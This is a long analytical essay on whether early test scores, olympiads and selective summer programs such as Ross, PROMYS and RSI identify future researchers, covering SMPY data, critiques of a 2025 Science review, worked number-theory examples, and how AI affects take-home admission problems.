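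A few people also account for much of the cohort's output. One person made 500 of the 872 musical productions. Seven people received more than three quarters of the grant money, and one of them received $9 million of the $26 million total. Three people made 44% of the software contributions. Averages such as "8.6 awards and accomplishments per person" therefore describe hardly anyone in the cohort.

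SMPY's researchers can fairly point out that these outcomes are rare for everybody and that many of the others became physicians, lawyers or engineers. That is a good defence of the test, but it does not help someone looking for people who will enter one particular career. In Cohort 3 and Duke's group combined, about 35 of 579 people had tenure at a research-intensive university by age 38 or 40, a precision of 6%. A funder who wanted ten future research professors would need to find about 170 children at this level, nearly half of the roughly 360 who turned 12 each year in the United States in the early 1980s. The ten professors would also be spread across subjects as different as law and musicology.

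### Graduate students who became leaders

Another way to find researchers is to wait until people have chosen a field. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) examined what can be predicted at that stage by following the 714 members of Cohort 5 for 25 years. In 1992 the members, all American citizens, were 24 or 25 on average and studying at departments ranked in the top 15 for their field. SMPY had invited all the women in each program and an equal number of randomly chosen men.

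The students answered long questionnaires about their education, interests, values, personality and working habits. They also sent in their scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the usual admissions test for American graduate schools. In 2016 and 2017 the researchers searched the web to see who had become a leader in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A person could qualify by meeting any one of six criteria:

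- tenure at a leading research university
- a senior executive position at a Fortune 500 company
- a senior position in government
- at least 20 patents
- at least 75 publications
- at least $2.75 million in federal research grants.

The researchers also counted as leaders eight people who did not meet the criteria but had done something comparable, including an astronaut. They counted the 24 people they could not trace as non-leaders.

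Of the cohort, 152 people (21%) qualified as leaders, including 26% of the men and 16% of the women. Only 81 people (11%) had tenure at a leading research university. Picking people who are already in a top doctoral program therefore yields a larger share of future leaders than testing 12-year-olds, but most of the people picked still don't become leaders. Only two of the 152 leaders had a graduate degree in computer science, while about half had one in engineering or chemistry.

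GRE scores did not separate leaders from non-leaders, but this is weak evidence for the threshold hypothesis because the GRE was too easy for these students. Their average on the quantitative part was 742 out of 800, and nearly a third of the men, leaders and non-leaders alike, had the maximum score. McCabe and colleagues say that the test cannot measure differences in mathematical ability within this group. *Accomplishments of top science and engineering graduate students after graduate school* found that quantitative ability did help predict who accomplished most, as did vocational interests, spouse's income and parenthood.

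McCabe and colleagues also found no clear differences between leaders and non-leaders in gifted programs, advanced courses or grade skipping. In graduate school, leaders of both sexes had described themselves as more self-confident and dominant than non-leaders did. Male leaders had slightly stronger scientific interests than male non-leaders and wanted less leisure.

The clearest difference was in working hours. In their mid-30s, the men who became leaders worked 56.5 hours a week, compared with 49.4 for the other men. The figures for women were 51.9 and 46.0. Some of this difference may be a result of success rather than a cause, since an assistant professor trying to get tenure has little choice about working long hours. That objection applies less to the graduate-school data, in which the women who became leaders spent about seven more hours a week on research and study than the other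 women, but there was no significant difference among the men.

The smaller differences deserve less weight. McCabe and colleagues compared leaders with non-leaders on 129 scales and items covering values, interests, personality, lifestyle and work preferences. They did this separately for men and women, which makes 258 comparisons. At a 5% significance level with no correction, about 13 of these would be significant even if leaders and non-leaders did not differ. They acknowledge the problem and ask readers to look at the overall pattern instead of single results. The pattern is believable, but nobody has yet tested it on a second cohort.

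### Volunteers, families and the old SAT

Everyone in Cohorts 1 to 3 had entered a talent search, and SMPY's surveys covered only those who answered. These people may have been more successful than the rest, or had happier memories. In the survey of the 1970s cohorts, two thirds of participants donated their $20 gift card to scholarships for summer programs. This suggests that people who liked such programs were more likely to reply, though the donors may simply not have needed the money.

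Non-response cannot explain the main result, though. Even if none of the 181 members of Cohort 3 outside the sample of 320 ever earned a doctorate, the rate for the whole cohort would be 28%, or 14 times the national rate. If nobody who did not respond to the survey of the 1970s cohorts had a patent, the rate there would fall from 8% to about 6%, compared with 1% nationally. The web searches also reduce the problem, because they do not depend on people volunteering.

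Family background is a more serious problem when talent-search members are compared with the whole population. Members' parents signed them up for a college entrance test, and such parents probably helped in many other ways. In Cohort 3, 30% of members had at least one parent born abroad, compared with 41% of those who did best on the combined measure of medicine, income and academic jobs. That difference is hard to explain if only the score mattered, and the inventor data from Bell, Chetty and colleagues also suggest that family background matters.

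The comparisons within the top 1% are less vulnerable, since all of those families had entered a search. Parents could still differ between the top and bottom quarters. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that a high score at 13 might reflect parental pressure and good schools as much as ability. Gelman thought that few parents in the 1970s pushed their children to take such tests early, and he recalled that he and the others took the SAT without preparing.

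If he is right, the old scores measure ability fairly well but are a poor guide to what a 700 means for a child who has taken a preparation course. The later change in the SAT's scale makes the comparison even harder. It would be reasonable to expect today's 700 scorers to do somewhat worse than Cohort 3, though nobody can say by how much.

### Prediction and cause

A score can predict success without causing it. Coaching a child from 400 to 700 would not give her the prospects of one who scored 700 without coaching, because it would raise her score much more than her reasoning ability. Recruiters can still use the score, since they only need to find people who are likely to do well, but high scores predict less once families start training for them.

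Many of the children in SMPY's searches also received advice or special schooling, so children whom a recruiter tests but doesn't help may have less successful careers.

Opportunity matters too, and the history of women's doctorates shows how much. Lubinski and colleagues compare three American studies of people in about the top 1% of ability:

| Study | Began | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
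|---|---|---|---|
| Terman's study | 1920s | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, a survey of high-school students | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY's 1970s cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The rate for men barely changed in half a century, while the rate for women rose about fivefold between the last two studies. The women in the earlier studies were about as able for their age, but universities and professions were much less open to them. A prediction from a test score therefore depends on which careers are open to the children when they grow up. SMPY's figures come from people who looked for their first jobs between about 1980 and the early 2000s.

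In *Study Updates*, Benbow and Lubinski (2026) told members of the 1970s cohorts that their next online survey will start in January 2027, about 15 years after the last one. Cohort 1 will then be in their late 60s and Cohort 2 in their early 60s, so the survey should cover nearly complete careers, including those of people who did their best work after 50.

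## Whether young high performers and adult leaders are the same people

SMPY started with able children and followed them into adulthood. Researchers can also start with eminent adults and ask how many of them an early test would have identified. The results are usually less favorable to early testing, and some psychologists and sports scientists have concluded that top young performers and top adult performers are mostly different people.

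### Terman's two misses

The best-known case comes from Lewis Terman's search for gifted children in California in the 1920s. Terman tested William Shockley, who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez, who later won one for his work on elementary particles. Both scored too low to get into the study. Alvarez was about 10 at the time, according to Nautilus. None of the 1,528 children Terman accepted won a Nobel Prize.

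Terman seems to have tested both future Nobel laureates as boys and rejected them for their IQ scores. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) accept this in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, but they disagree with the critics who have used the story since the early 1990s as proof that his method, or IQ testing in general, doesn't work. They simulated his search, starting with 168,000 candidates and allowing for the unreliability of the scores. In the simulation, Terman was unlikely to find a future laureate, mostly because so few people win Nobel Prizes and his cut-off was so high. The changes that would have let him find one or both of the boys were impractical.

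Terman accepted only about 0.9% of the candidates, so even an extremely good test would probably have missed two future Nobel laureates among them. Suppose the accepted children were 20 times as likely as the rejected ones to win the prize. By a rough calculation, each future laureate would still have had only about a 16% chance of getting in, and there would have been a 71% chance of Terman missing both.

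The two misses are therefore weak evidence against the test. They do show that someone can become a great scientist without a very high IQ score as a child, but finding out how common such misses are would take much larger samples. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence requires measuring several abilities and also traits other than ability.

### The review in *Science*

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, tried to supply them. Their review appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and covers 19 datasets with 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and opera composers. It makes three main claims:

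1. Exceptional young performers and exceptional adults in the same field are nearly 90% different people.
2. Among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had performed worse when young than those who ended up just below it.
3. The very best adults had practised their own discipline less than those just below them, and had spent more time on other disciplines.

All three would be bad news for anyone who plans to find future researchers at 13. But much of the evidence comes from sport, which Güllich and colleagues consider the best testing ground because it has objective, international measures of performance. These are the main comparisons behind the first two claims:

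| Field | Early measure | Later measure | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic sports | International junior championships | International senior championships | More than 50,000 |
| Chess | World top 10 under age 14 | World top 10 as an adult | 77 juniors, 26 adults |
| Childhood ability | Top 1% at age 12 | Top 5% of salaries in the mid-30s | 2,329 children |
| Physics and chemistry | Citations over the 28 years before the award or nomination | Nobel Prize or only a nomination | 330 laureates, 1,595 nominees |

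The scientists in the last row were already publishing when the "early" period began. Another dataset compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of the country's top national science prize. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to get their first professorship. Two other datasets cover scientists' hobbies and outside professions, and the changes of topic before their most successful periods. None of the science datasets includes childhood test results, so the review has no direct evidence on whether future scientists stand out at 13.

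The claim that young high performers and adult leaders are different people is based on data about athletes, chess players and British students, and on several comparisons between early academic success and later salary. None of the data is about scientists. In the British data, "top university students" means graduates of the Russell Group, a set of universities that about 5% of the population attends.

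### What "90% different" means

The 90% figure combines two shares. In the athletics data, 18% of international-level juniors later reached the same level as seniors, and 28% of international-level seniors had reached it as juniors. These are the precision and the coverage of junior success as a way of picking senior internationals. If *P* is the precision and *C* is the coverage, Güllich and colleagues calculate the overlap as

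overlap = *P* / (1 + *P* × (1 − *C*) / *C*)

The overlap between the two groups is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. If 180 of 1,000 elite juniors become elite seniors, and those 180 are 28% of all elite seniors, there are about 643 elite seniors. The two groups together then contain 1,000 + 643 − 180 = 1,463 people, of whom 180, or 12%, are in both. (The review gives 13%, presumably from unrounded figures.) The other 88% were elite at only one age.

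An overlap of 12% suggests that youth performance has some predictive value, because chance would produce an overlap of less than 0.5% if fewer than 1% of athletes are elite at either age. The highest possible overlap depends on the sizes of the groups. If one group is the top 1% of children and the other is the top 5% of adults, at most 20% of the adults can come from the first group, even with perfect prediction.

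| Share of the top-1% children who reach the adult top 5% | Overlap | "Different people" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (chance) | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100% (perfect prediction) | 20% | 80% |

Even if the children a test selected were ten times as likely as chance would predict to reach the top group, the headline would still be "91% different people".

In their review, Güllich and colleagues write that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners in their mid-30s are 99% different people. The children are SMPY members, so this is the review's most relevant figure for talent searches. It is much closer to chance than to perfect prediction. If the two groups are exactly 1% and 5% of the population, an overlap that rounds to 1% means that between 3% and 9% of the children became top earners, compared with 5% by chance.

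If that is right, ability at 12 poorly predicted earning a very high salary at 35. But salary is a poor measure of success in research, and many scientists and physicians have only recently finished their training at that age. Compared with the population, SMPY's members did much better on doctorates and patents.

The figure also contains less evidence than it appears to. The forward half comes from SMPY data, and the backward half cites a United States Census table of incomes covering 3.9 million people. The Census does not record childhood test scores, so the table cannot show how today's top earners scored at 12. Presumably Güllich and colleagues calculated the backward share from the forward share and the sizes of the groups. That calculation is legitimate, but it makes the 99% depend on how one sample of high scorers turned out.

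### How much likelier early stars are to succeed

The computer scientist Alex Dimakis accused the review of a base-rate fallacy, in a post that bubbles.town partly reproduces. He argues that ordinary young people so outnumber young stars that most adult stars will have been ordinary when young, even if being a young star is an advantage, which he puts at 40 times.

Güllich and colleagues concede this point in the review itself, writing that athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior ones. That figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the difference in probability. Since 18% of the juniors succeed, they are about 41 times as likely to do so, which is close to Dimakis's figure. Güllich and colleagues add that the juniors are under 1% of all athletes, while more than 70% of senior internationals come from the rest.

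So they did not overlook the base rate, but their practical advice is harder to defend. They write that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding future world-class performers, and recommend looking for children who are above average but not at the top, and who practise several disciplines. A scout who followed this advice would pass over a group with about 40 times the usual chance of success in favour of a much larger group whose chances nobody has measured.

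### Collider bias

The claim that the very best adults performed worse when young than those just below them rests on three comparisons. As teenagers, world-class athletes performed worse than those who later reached only national class. Early in their careers, Nobel laureates were cited less than nominees who never won. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower.

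Many critics have attributed this to collider bias, a false association between two traits that appears when researchers study only people selected by something both traits influence. Suppose a country has 1,000 young mathematicians, of whom 100 win a student prize. Later, 40 of the prize-winners and 45 of the other 900 prove a major theorem. Prize-winners are therefore eight times as likely as the rest to prove one (40% compared with 5%).

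Now suppose that the national academy elects everyone who has won the prize or proved a major theorem, and that a researcher studies only its 145 members. Of the 100 members who won the prize, 40% have proved a major theorem. The other 45 have all proved one, because they couldn't have been elected otherwise. The researcher would see a strong negative link between early and late success, and might advise the country to stop giving prizes to students.

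*Right-Tail Range Restriction* (Kell and Wai, 2019) cites studies in which taller professional basketball players perform no better than shorter ones, and sometimes worse. Height helps people become professionals, so a short man who gets into the league has to be unusually good at something else. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) made the same comparison when the review came out.

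In a short note, the genetic epidemiologist Michel Nivard simulated a population in which early and adult performance are positively related and selection into the elite depends on both. Within the elite, the relationship turned negative, which he concluded "is the mechanical consequence of selection", as quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias*. A 2026 preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, uses both simulations and real data from chess and athletics. It reports that selection alone can weaken or reverse a relationship, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

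Güllich and colleagues had anticipated some statistical objections, arguing that neither a narrow range of performance nor regression to the mean can explain their results, since neither would turn a positive link into a negative one. They are right about regression to the mean and, in the simplest case, about a narrow range. But collider bias can reverse a link, and their answer doesn't address it. No reply to the critics appears among the newest journal articles on the publication list of Macnamara (2026), one of the four authors.

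The critics may have claimed too much, though. In Nivard's simulations, early performance helps determine who gets into the sample, whereas the review's comparisons mostly start with adults grouped by adult achievement. If adult performance alone determines who is in the sample, and its relation to early performance is linear, selection weakens the link between the two without reversing it. A commenter at The Common Reader who accuses the review of collider bias also says that starting with elite adults and looking back would have avoided the problem.

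It therefore matters a great deal whether early performance affected who got into each sample. It probably did for the Nobel nominees, because scientists nominate colleagues partly on the strength of their whole careers. A scientist with a modest early record would need a prize-winning discovery to be nominated, but one with a brilliant early record could be nominated without one. The world chess ranking is different because it depends on recent results. But the chess comparison involves only 15 players in one group and 9 in the other, and some of them were 14 years old decades before others, when young players had much less help from computers.

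The review by Güllich and colleagues also oddly lists the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand among eminent adults who had seemed less remarkable when young. Another commenter at The Common Reader points out that Anand played for India's senior team at 15, won the national championship at 16 and became world junior champion at 17.

Other fields show the opposite of the review's pattern. Kell and Wai looked at how many very successful Americans had attended universities whose average test scores were in about the top 1%. Among people worth at least $30 million, 34% had, compared with 43% of billionaires. Among House members, 21% had, compared with 41% of senators. Connections and family money could explain some of this, and a person's university is a crude measure of their ability. Still, the negative link clearly doesn't hold in every field.

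The evidence for breadth has a similar weakness because it also compares the best with the nearly best. Nobel laureates had worked or studied in more fields than winners of national awards, and on average had two serious hobbies. One explanation from Güllich and colleagues is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. This is plausible, and a mathematics program could easily act on it by letting students take a course in another subject. But laureates may be more energetic or curious than their colleagues, in which case the hobbies did not cause the prizes.

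These arguments about laureates and nominees matter little for choosing children, because a recruiter has to choose from all 13-year-olds and cannot restrict the search to future Nobel nominees. Even if the review is right about the very best adults, it presents no evidence that children with top scores have worse prospects than other children, and its own athletics figures strongly suggest that they have better prospects.

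### Olympiad contestants who became mathematicians

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a better test for at least one science. Each country sends up to six high-school students, who attempt six problems worth a total of 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) looked up the mathematics doctorates, publications and citations of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Because the sample includes every contestant, it was not selected on adult success.

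About 22% of the contestants earned a PhD in mathematics, a third of them at one of the world's top ten departments. One percent spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour for researchers, and 0.2% won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Higher scorers did better on all of these measures. Each extra point went with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations, according to *Invisible Geniuses*, the University of Bath's summary of the study. If those increases compound, a contestant who scored 30 would on average have about 30% more publications and 55% more citations than one who scored 20. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with a PhD from a top-ten department.

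Olympiad contestants are already an extremely select group, and those with the best scores went on to do the most mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early stars fall behind at the highest level. Agarwal and Gaule had not assumed this result, because Olympiad problems have known solutions that contestants must find alone in a few hours, whereas researchers also have to think of concepts and choose questions.

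A high score could also help a career directly, for instance by getting a gold medalist into a better university. To check this, Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one. In an earlier draft (Gaulé 2018), they conclude that the link between scores and later careers reflects underlying talent rather than early success leading to later success. "Talent" here means skill at solving problems as a teenager, which could come from practice as much as from innate ability.

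The olympiad results support testing older students more clearly than testing at 13. Contestants can be as old as 19, and most have spent years on competition mathematics. They have already shown that they like the subject, unlike a 12-year-old who takes the SAT because a letter came from school. The study also measured only mathematical output, so a contestant who became an outstanding biologist counts as having produced almost nothing.

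Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer mathematics publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule roughly estimate that closing the gaps between countries would raise the contestants' total publications by 10% and citations by 17%.

This gap is much smaller than the tenfold difference between rich and poorer American families in the inventor study by Bell, Chetty and colleagues. Agarwal and Gaule think their gap understates the effect of being born in a poor country, since anyone who reaches the olympiad has already overcome many obstacles. The data leave out children who never had a teacher aware of the competition. Contestants from poorer countries are an unusually good opportunity for a recruiter, because their ability is already on public record and many seem to lack the chance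 to use it.

### Good precision and poor coverage

An early search can pick people who are far more likely than others to succeed and still miss most of those who do. Among international-level junior athletes, 18% become senior internationals. That is about 40 times the rate among other athletes, the figure that defenders of early selection tend to quote. Critics tend to quote the 72% of senior internationals whom a search limited to those juniors would miss.

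For the rarest achievements, a contest can include many of the people who eventually succeed, even though very few contestants do. About 9 of the 4,710 olympiad contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal, yet roughly half of recent Fields medallists had competed in the olympiad. Sending every contestant a book about an unfamiliar research field would therefore be a cheap way to reach a good share of the best future mathematicians, but paying for every contestant's education in the hope of a Fields Medal would be far too expensive.

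A recruiter can reasonably use early scores to decide whom to contact first, but using them to reject people later is a much worse idea. A funder that gave fellowships only to people it had found at 13 would probably reject most of the best applicants. It could avoid this fairly easily by also recruiting university and graduate students, whose interests are much clearer.

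## How Ross, PROMYS and the Research Science Institute select and teach

Talent-search tests take a few hours, while applicants to Ross and PROMYS can spend weeks on the admission problems. Admitted students then spend six weeks on little except mathematics. The Research Science Institute also lasts six weeks, but its students spend most of that time on research projects.

### A day at the Ross Program

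A weekday at Ross starts with a lecture on number theory. Students then meet in small "family groups", each led by a counselor, who is usually a university student. The lecture and discussion take about three hours in total and are the only compulsory activities, according to the Ross Program's *Math at Ross*. *Life at Ross* says the program still expects students to spend most of their waking hours on mathematics, including weekends, and asks them to save new films and favorite shows for after the camp. Students work with pencil and paper, and the program's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells them to stay off phones and laptops except in an occasional workshop.

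Students spend most of this time on problem sets. The Ross Program's *Problem Sets* lists four kinds of question: terminology, numerical calculations, explorations and "PODASIPs", short for "prove or disprove and salvage if possible". In a PODASIP, students get a statement that may be false and, if it is, look for a similar one that is true.

According to Kuhn, a former participant, students have to prove everything directly from the axioms, which led to a joke that "full rigor leads to rigor mortis". Kuhn mentions a statement that looks too trivial to need a proof: if *a* is divisible by *b*, then *b* < *a*. This is false as stated, because 6 is divisible by 6 and 0 is divisible by 5. It becomes true if both numbers are positive and the conclusion is *b* ≤ *a*. Then *a* = *bk* for some positive whole number *k*, and since *k* is at least 1, *a* is at least *b*. Even this proof assumes that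 there is no whole number between 0 and 1.

Students hand their work to their counselor, who comments on it and often sends it back for revision. There are no numerical grades. A student at the online 2021 session writes in the magazine Teen Ink about having to redo the proof of (−*a*)(−*b*) = *ab* three times.

That proof is a good illustration of Arnold Ross's motto, "Think deeply of simple things", which Art of Problem Solving's *The Ross Program* gives in this form. (The camp now writes "about" instead of "of".) Most children learn at school that a minus times a minus is a plus, but few could say why. One proof adds *a*(−*b*) to each side:

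(−*a*)(−*b*) + *a*(−*b*) = (−*a* + *a*)(−*b*) = 0

*ab* + *a*(−*b*) = *a*(*b* + (−*b*)) = 0

Both sums are zero, so (−*a*)(−*b*) and *ab* are equal. (The rule that zero times anything is zero also needs a proof, which is easy to overlook.) The argument uses only a few rules of arithmetic, so it also works for polynomials and anything else that obeys those rules. A student who notices this has more or less discovered the idea of a ring, which mathematicians usually meet at university.

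"Simple" in the motto means that the question is easy to understand, though the answer may be very hard. Arnold Ross chose number theory because, as the Ross Program quotes him, it is "a valuable source for nontrivial but accessible problems". It also requires little background, so a student from a weak school should be at less of a disadvantage than in a course that builds on calculus. The camp's organisers are convinced that concentrating on one subject is far more valuable than short overviews of many. This seems plausible for learning to do research, but they don't compare their students with those who took a broader course.

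### Which primes are sums of two squares

Students at Ross look for patterns, make conjectures, test them on more examples, and then write and polish proofs. A classic example is the question of which prime numbers are the sum of two squares. For instance, 13 is (4 + 9), but 7 is not.

The obvious way to start is with a table:

| Prime | Sum of two squares | Remainder when divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
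| 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 3 | none | 3 |
| 5 | 1 + 4 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 3 |
| 11 | none | 3 |
| 13 | 4 + 9 | 1 |
| 17 | 1 + 16 | 1 |
| 19 | none | 3 |
| 23 | none | 3 |
| 29 | 4 + 25 | 1 |
| 31 | none | 3 |
| 37 | 1 + 36 | 1 |

Filling in the second column mainly requires care. To rule out 23, for example, a student subtracts 1, 4, 9 and 16 from it and checks that no result is a square.

The third column takes some imagination, since the number 4 does not appear in the question. A student might try last digits first, but 7 and 17 both end in 7 and only 17 is a sum of two squares. Trying remainders eventually leads to the conjecture that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. The next few primes fit this pattern, as 41 is 16 + 25 and 43 is not a sum of two squares.

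Half of the conjecture has a short proof. The square of an even number is a multiple of 4, and the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, because (2*k* + 1)² = 4(*k*² + *k*) + 1. The sum of two squares therefore leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, never 3. The student learns from this proof to reduce infinitely many cases to two, even and odd.

This argument works for all whole numbers, but the other half of the claim does not extend to all of them, since 21 has a remainder of 1 and is not a sum of two squares. A student who guessed that it would extend has to restrict the claim to primes again, and now knows that the proof must use the fact that *p* is prime.

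That proof is much harder. For a prime *p* with a remainder of 1, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Find a whole number *x* for which *x*² + 1 is a multiple of *p*. A standard result, Wilson's theorem, guarantees that there is one. For 13, *x* = 5 works, because 26 is twice 13.
2. List all pairs (*a*, *b*) of whole numbers from 0 up to the square root of *p*. There are always more than *p* of these pairs. For 13 there are 16.
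3. For each pair, work out the remainder of *a* − *xb* on division by *p*. There are only *p* possible remainders, so two pairs must have the same one. For 13, the pairs (3, 0) and (0, 2) both give 3.
4. Subtract one of these pairs from the other to get a new pair (*u*, *v*), here (3, −2). Then *u* − *xv* is a multiple of *p*, and by the choice of *x*, so is *u*² + *v*². But *u*² + *v*² is more than 0 and less than 2*p*, so it must equal *p*. For 13, it is 9 + 4.

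Very few 16-year-olds would think of all this unaided. A good problem set gives them the pieces separately, perhaps over several days, and lets them discover that they fit together. This teaches them to use an old result for a new purpose and to stay with a problem after their first few ideas fail.

The proof also leads to new questions, such as which non-prime numbers are sums of two squares. Another approach turns the question about squares into one about factorization, using Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i*² = −1. In this larger system 7 is still prime, but 13 is not, because it equals (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Pioneer Academics' *The Ross Mathematics Program* (2026) includes Gaussian integers among the camp's topics.

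### What PROMYS kept and what it added

PROMYS's founders had been students at Ross, and they kept most of its method. Each weekday starts with a number theory lecture from 9:00 to 10:30. Students then collect a new problem set and go over the previous day's work with a counselor. They have 1.5 to 3.5 hours of scheduled classes a day, according to PROMYS, and spend most of the rest designing numerical experiments, making conjectures and trying to prove them. The Ross Program calls PROMYS the summer camp most similar to its own.

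PROMYS differs from Ross mainly in offering more than number theory. The PROMYS (2026) student flyer lists exploration labs, advanced seminars, mentored research and dozens of short courses and guest lectures. First-year students still concentrate on number theory, and the advanced seminars are mostly for returning students. PROMYS also runs programs for secondary-school teachers and a free outreach program for students in Massachusetts, according to Pioneer Academics' *The Program in Mathematics for Young Scientists (PROMYS)* (2026). The Ross Program itself grew out of a course for teachers. A teacher who learns to run a class this way could reach many more students than a camp can house.

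### Research at the Research Science Institute

Students at the Research Science Institute take classes for only one week. They then spend four and a half weeks doing research with a scientist or engineer, and in the last week they present a paper and a talk to a panel of judges. The Center for Excellence in Education's *Students Earn Top Awards at CEE’s 43rd Annual Research Science Institute* (2026) gives this schedule for the most recent session.

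About a dozen of the students do projects in mathematics, according to the MIT Mathematics Department. Typically, a professor suggests the problem and a graduate student mentors the student. MIT PRIMES's *Award-winning RSI Projects Supervised by PRIMES staff* describes a 1997 project in which Pavel Etingof gave Travis Schedler a problem about the quantum Yang–Baxter equation, which comes from mathematical physics. Alexander Soloviev, a graduate student, mentored him, and two years later the three published a paper in the *Duke Mathematical Journal*. The list consists of prize-winners, so most projects presumably don't go nearly as well.

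The Research Science Institute's four and a half weeks is very little time for research. Khovanova (2010) points out in *PRIMES and RSI* that PRIMES, a similar MIT program that began around 2010, gives high-school students about a year. She had coordinated the mathematics part of the Research Science Institute for two years and was about to become head mentor at PRIMES. A mentor with only a few weeks has to find a problem that a beginner can understand in days and make some progress on in a month, so the student doesn't do the work of finding a problem, which is a large part of research.

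A good paper from the Research Science Institute shows that a student can learn quickly, follow a plan and explain the result, but it is weaker evidence that the student can choose a problem worth solving. Ross students practise asking questions, but mostly about mathematics that experts already understand. Their first-year course does not include reading recent papers or working on unsolved problems.

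### Admission by problem set and by record

Applicants to Ross and PROMYS submit a transcript, a teacher's recommendation and short written answers, and Ross also requires a video. But they probably spend most of their application time on a set of difficult problems. Many applicants think about the problems for weeks, according to PROMYS's *Student Application*, and PROMYS accepts attempted solutions as well as complete ones.

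One problem in the Ross Program's 2025 application is about "number wheels", which are polygons with an even number of corners and a number at each corner. A wheel is balanced if any two neighboring numbers have the same sum as the two numbers opposite them. A hexagon with the numbers 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 3 in that order is balanced, since 5 + 1 = 2 + 4 and the other pairs also match. Wheels in which opposite numbers are equal are always balanced, and applicants have to find out when there are other balanced wheels.

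A few examples suggest that hexagons have other solutions but squares and octagons don't. The differences between opposite numbers explain why. Subtracting the opposite number from each number in the hexagon above gives 3, −3, 3, −3 and so on. In any balanced wheel, these differences have the same size and alternate in sign. Half a turn later, the same two numbers are subtracted in the opposite order, so the sign must be reversed. Unless all the differences are zero, alternating signs are reversed after half a turn only if half the number of corners is odd. In the last part of the problem, applicants can make up their own questions about wheels and see how far they get.

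A timed test can show whether applicants solve a problem quickly, but it can hardly measure what they do with that invitation, such as whether they would still be thinking about a problem ten days later or could write a three-page proof that a stranger can follow. The problems also reveal interest, because a teenager who doesn't enjoy mathematics is unlikely to spend weeks of the school year on them.

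However, an applicant whose parent is a mathematician can get help at home, and one with a job after school has less time to explore. A supervised test is fairer in these respects.

The Research Science Institute chooses students mainly by what they have already done. The Center for Excellence in Education's *Eighty-Four High School Students Selected* (2015) lists the criteria as school records, essays, standardized test scores, teachers' recommendations, research experience, leadership potential, and awards in mathematics and science. A committee of educators and alumni reads the applications, which can include evidence that neither a test nor a problem set would provide, such as a finished experiment or the opinion of a teacher who has watched a student work for a year. But students who live near a university and know someone with a laboratory can get research experience much more easily.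 The criteria also overlap with a talent search's, because they include test scores and many science and mathematics awards come from timed contests.

None of the three programs seems to have published a study of how well its admissions criteria predict later research. The best argument for the problem sets is that they resemble the work students will do at the camp.

### Take-home problems and AI

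A take-home problem set is useful only if applicants do it themselves. The Ross Program (2020) told applicants to work independently and not to look for answers on websites, in books or from other people. Generative AI has made such a rule far easier to break, because a chatbot can write a solution to a problem that has no answer online.

By 2026 chatbots could do much harder mathematics than this. A research program for undergraduates at the University of Minnesota Duluth gives each student an open problem from a recent paper. Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) report in *All Quiet on the AI Front* that they tried some of the candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.4 Pro a month before the 2026 session. With little more prompting than "keep trying", it settled 8 of the 20, and many of the solutions would have made excellent student papers. Problems for high-school applicants are presumably much easier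 for it.

PROMYS's new policy for 2026 strictly prohibits AI tools and answers from the internet. The program warns that it may interview applicants, and it asks them to keep their scratch work in case they have to show how they reached a solution. Canada/USA Mathcamp, another summer program with a take-home test, has a similar ban. Its *Policy on Getting Help* forbids even asking ChatGPT to write code, but allows books and websites for background if applicants cite them. Its *Policy on Getting Help on Written Responses* also forbids applicants to have AI write their personal answers. Ross's 2025 rules required applicants to submit their own work and credit any resources they used. Its general application page for 2026 doesn't mention AI, although the problem sheet may well.

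Defant and his co-organisers decided against banning AI at Duluth, partly because they thought a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce fairly and would damage trust between students and mentors. Duluth's students had already been admitted, so they had less reason to cheat than applicants do. If anything, a ban without checks is riskier in admissions, because honest applicants compete against others who ignore the ban.

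Interviews are probably the best check, because it is hard to answer questions about a proof you don't understand. They also seem feasible. Pioneer Academics estimates that PROMYS accepts around 10% of applicants, which would mean about 800 applications for 80 places. Interviewing the best 150 for 20 minutes each would take 50 hours. But an interview tests whether applicants understand a solution, and some will be able to explain an idea they got from a chatbot. It also brings back some of the time pressure that take-home problems avoid. For now, AI has made supervised tests more valuable relative to problem sets than they were five years ago.

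The Research Science Institute has a related difficulty with its projects. At Duluth, where undergraduates had nine weeks, the organisers discarded the problems on which ChatGPT had made substantial progress. The remaining ones were harder than usual, which frustrated some students. A high-school student with half that time has far fewer suitable problems to choose from, and AI will probably solve more of them each year.

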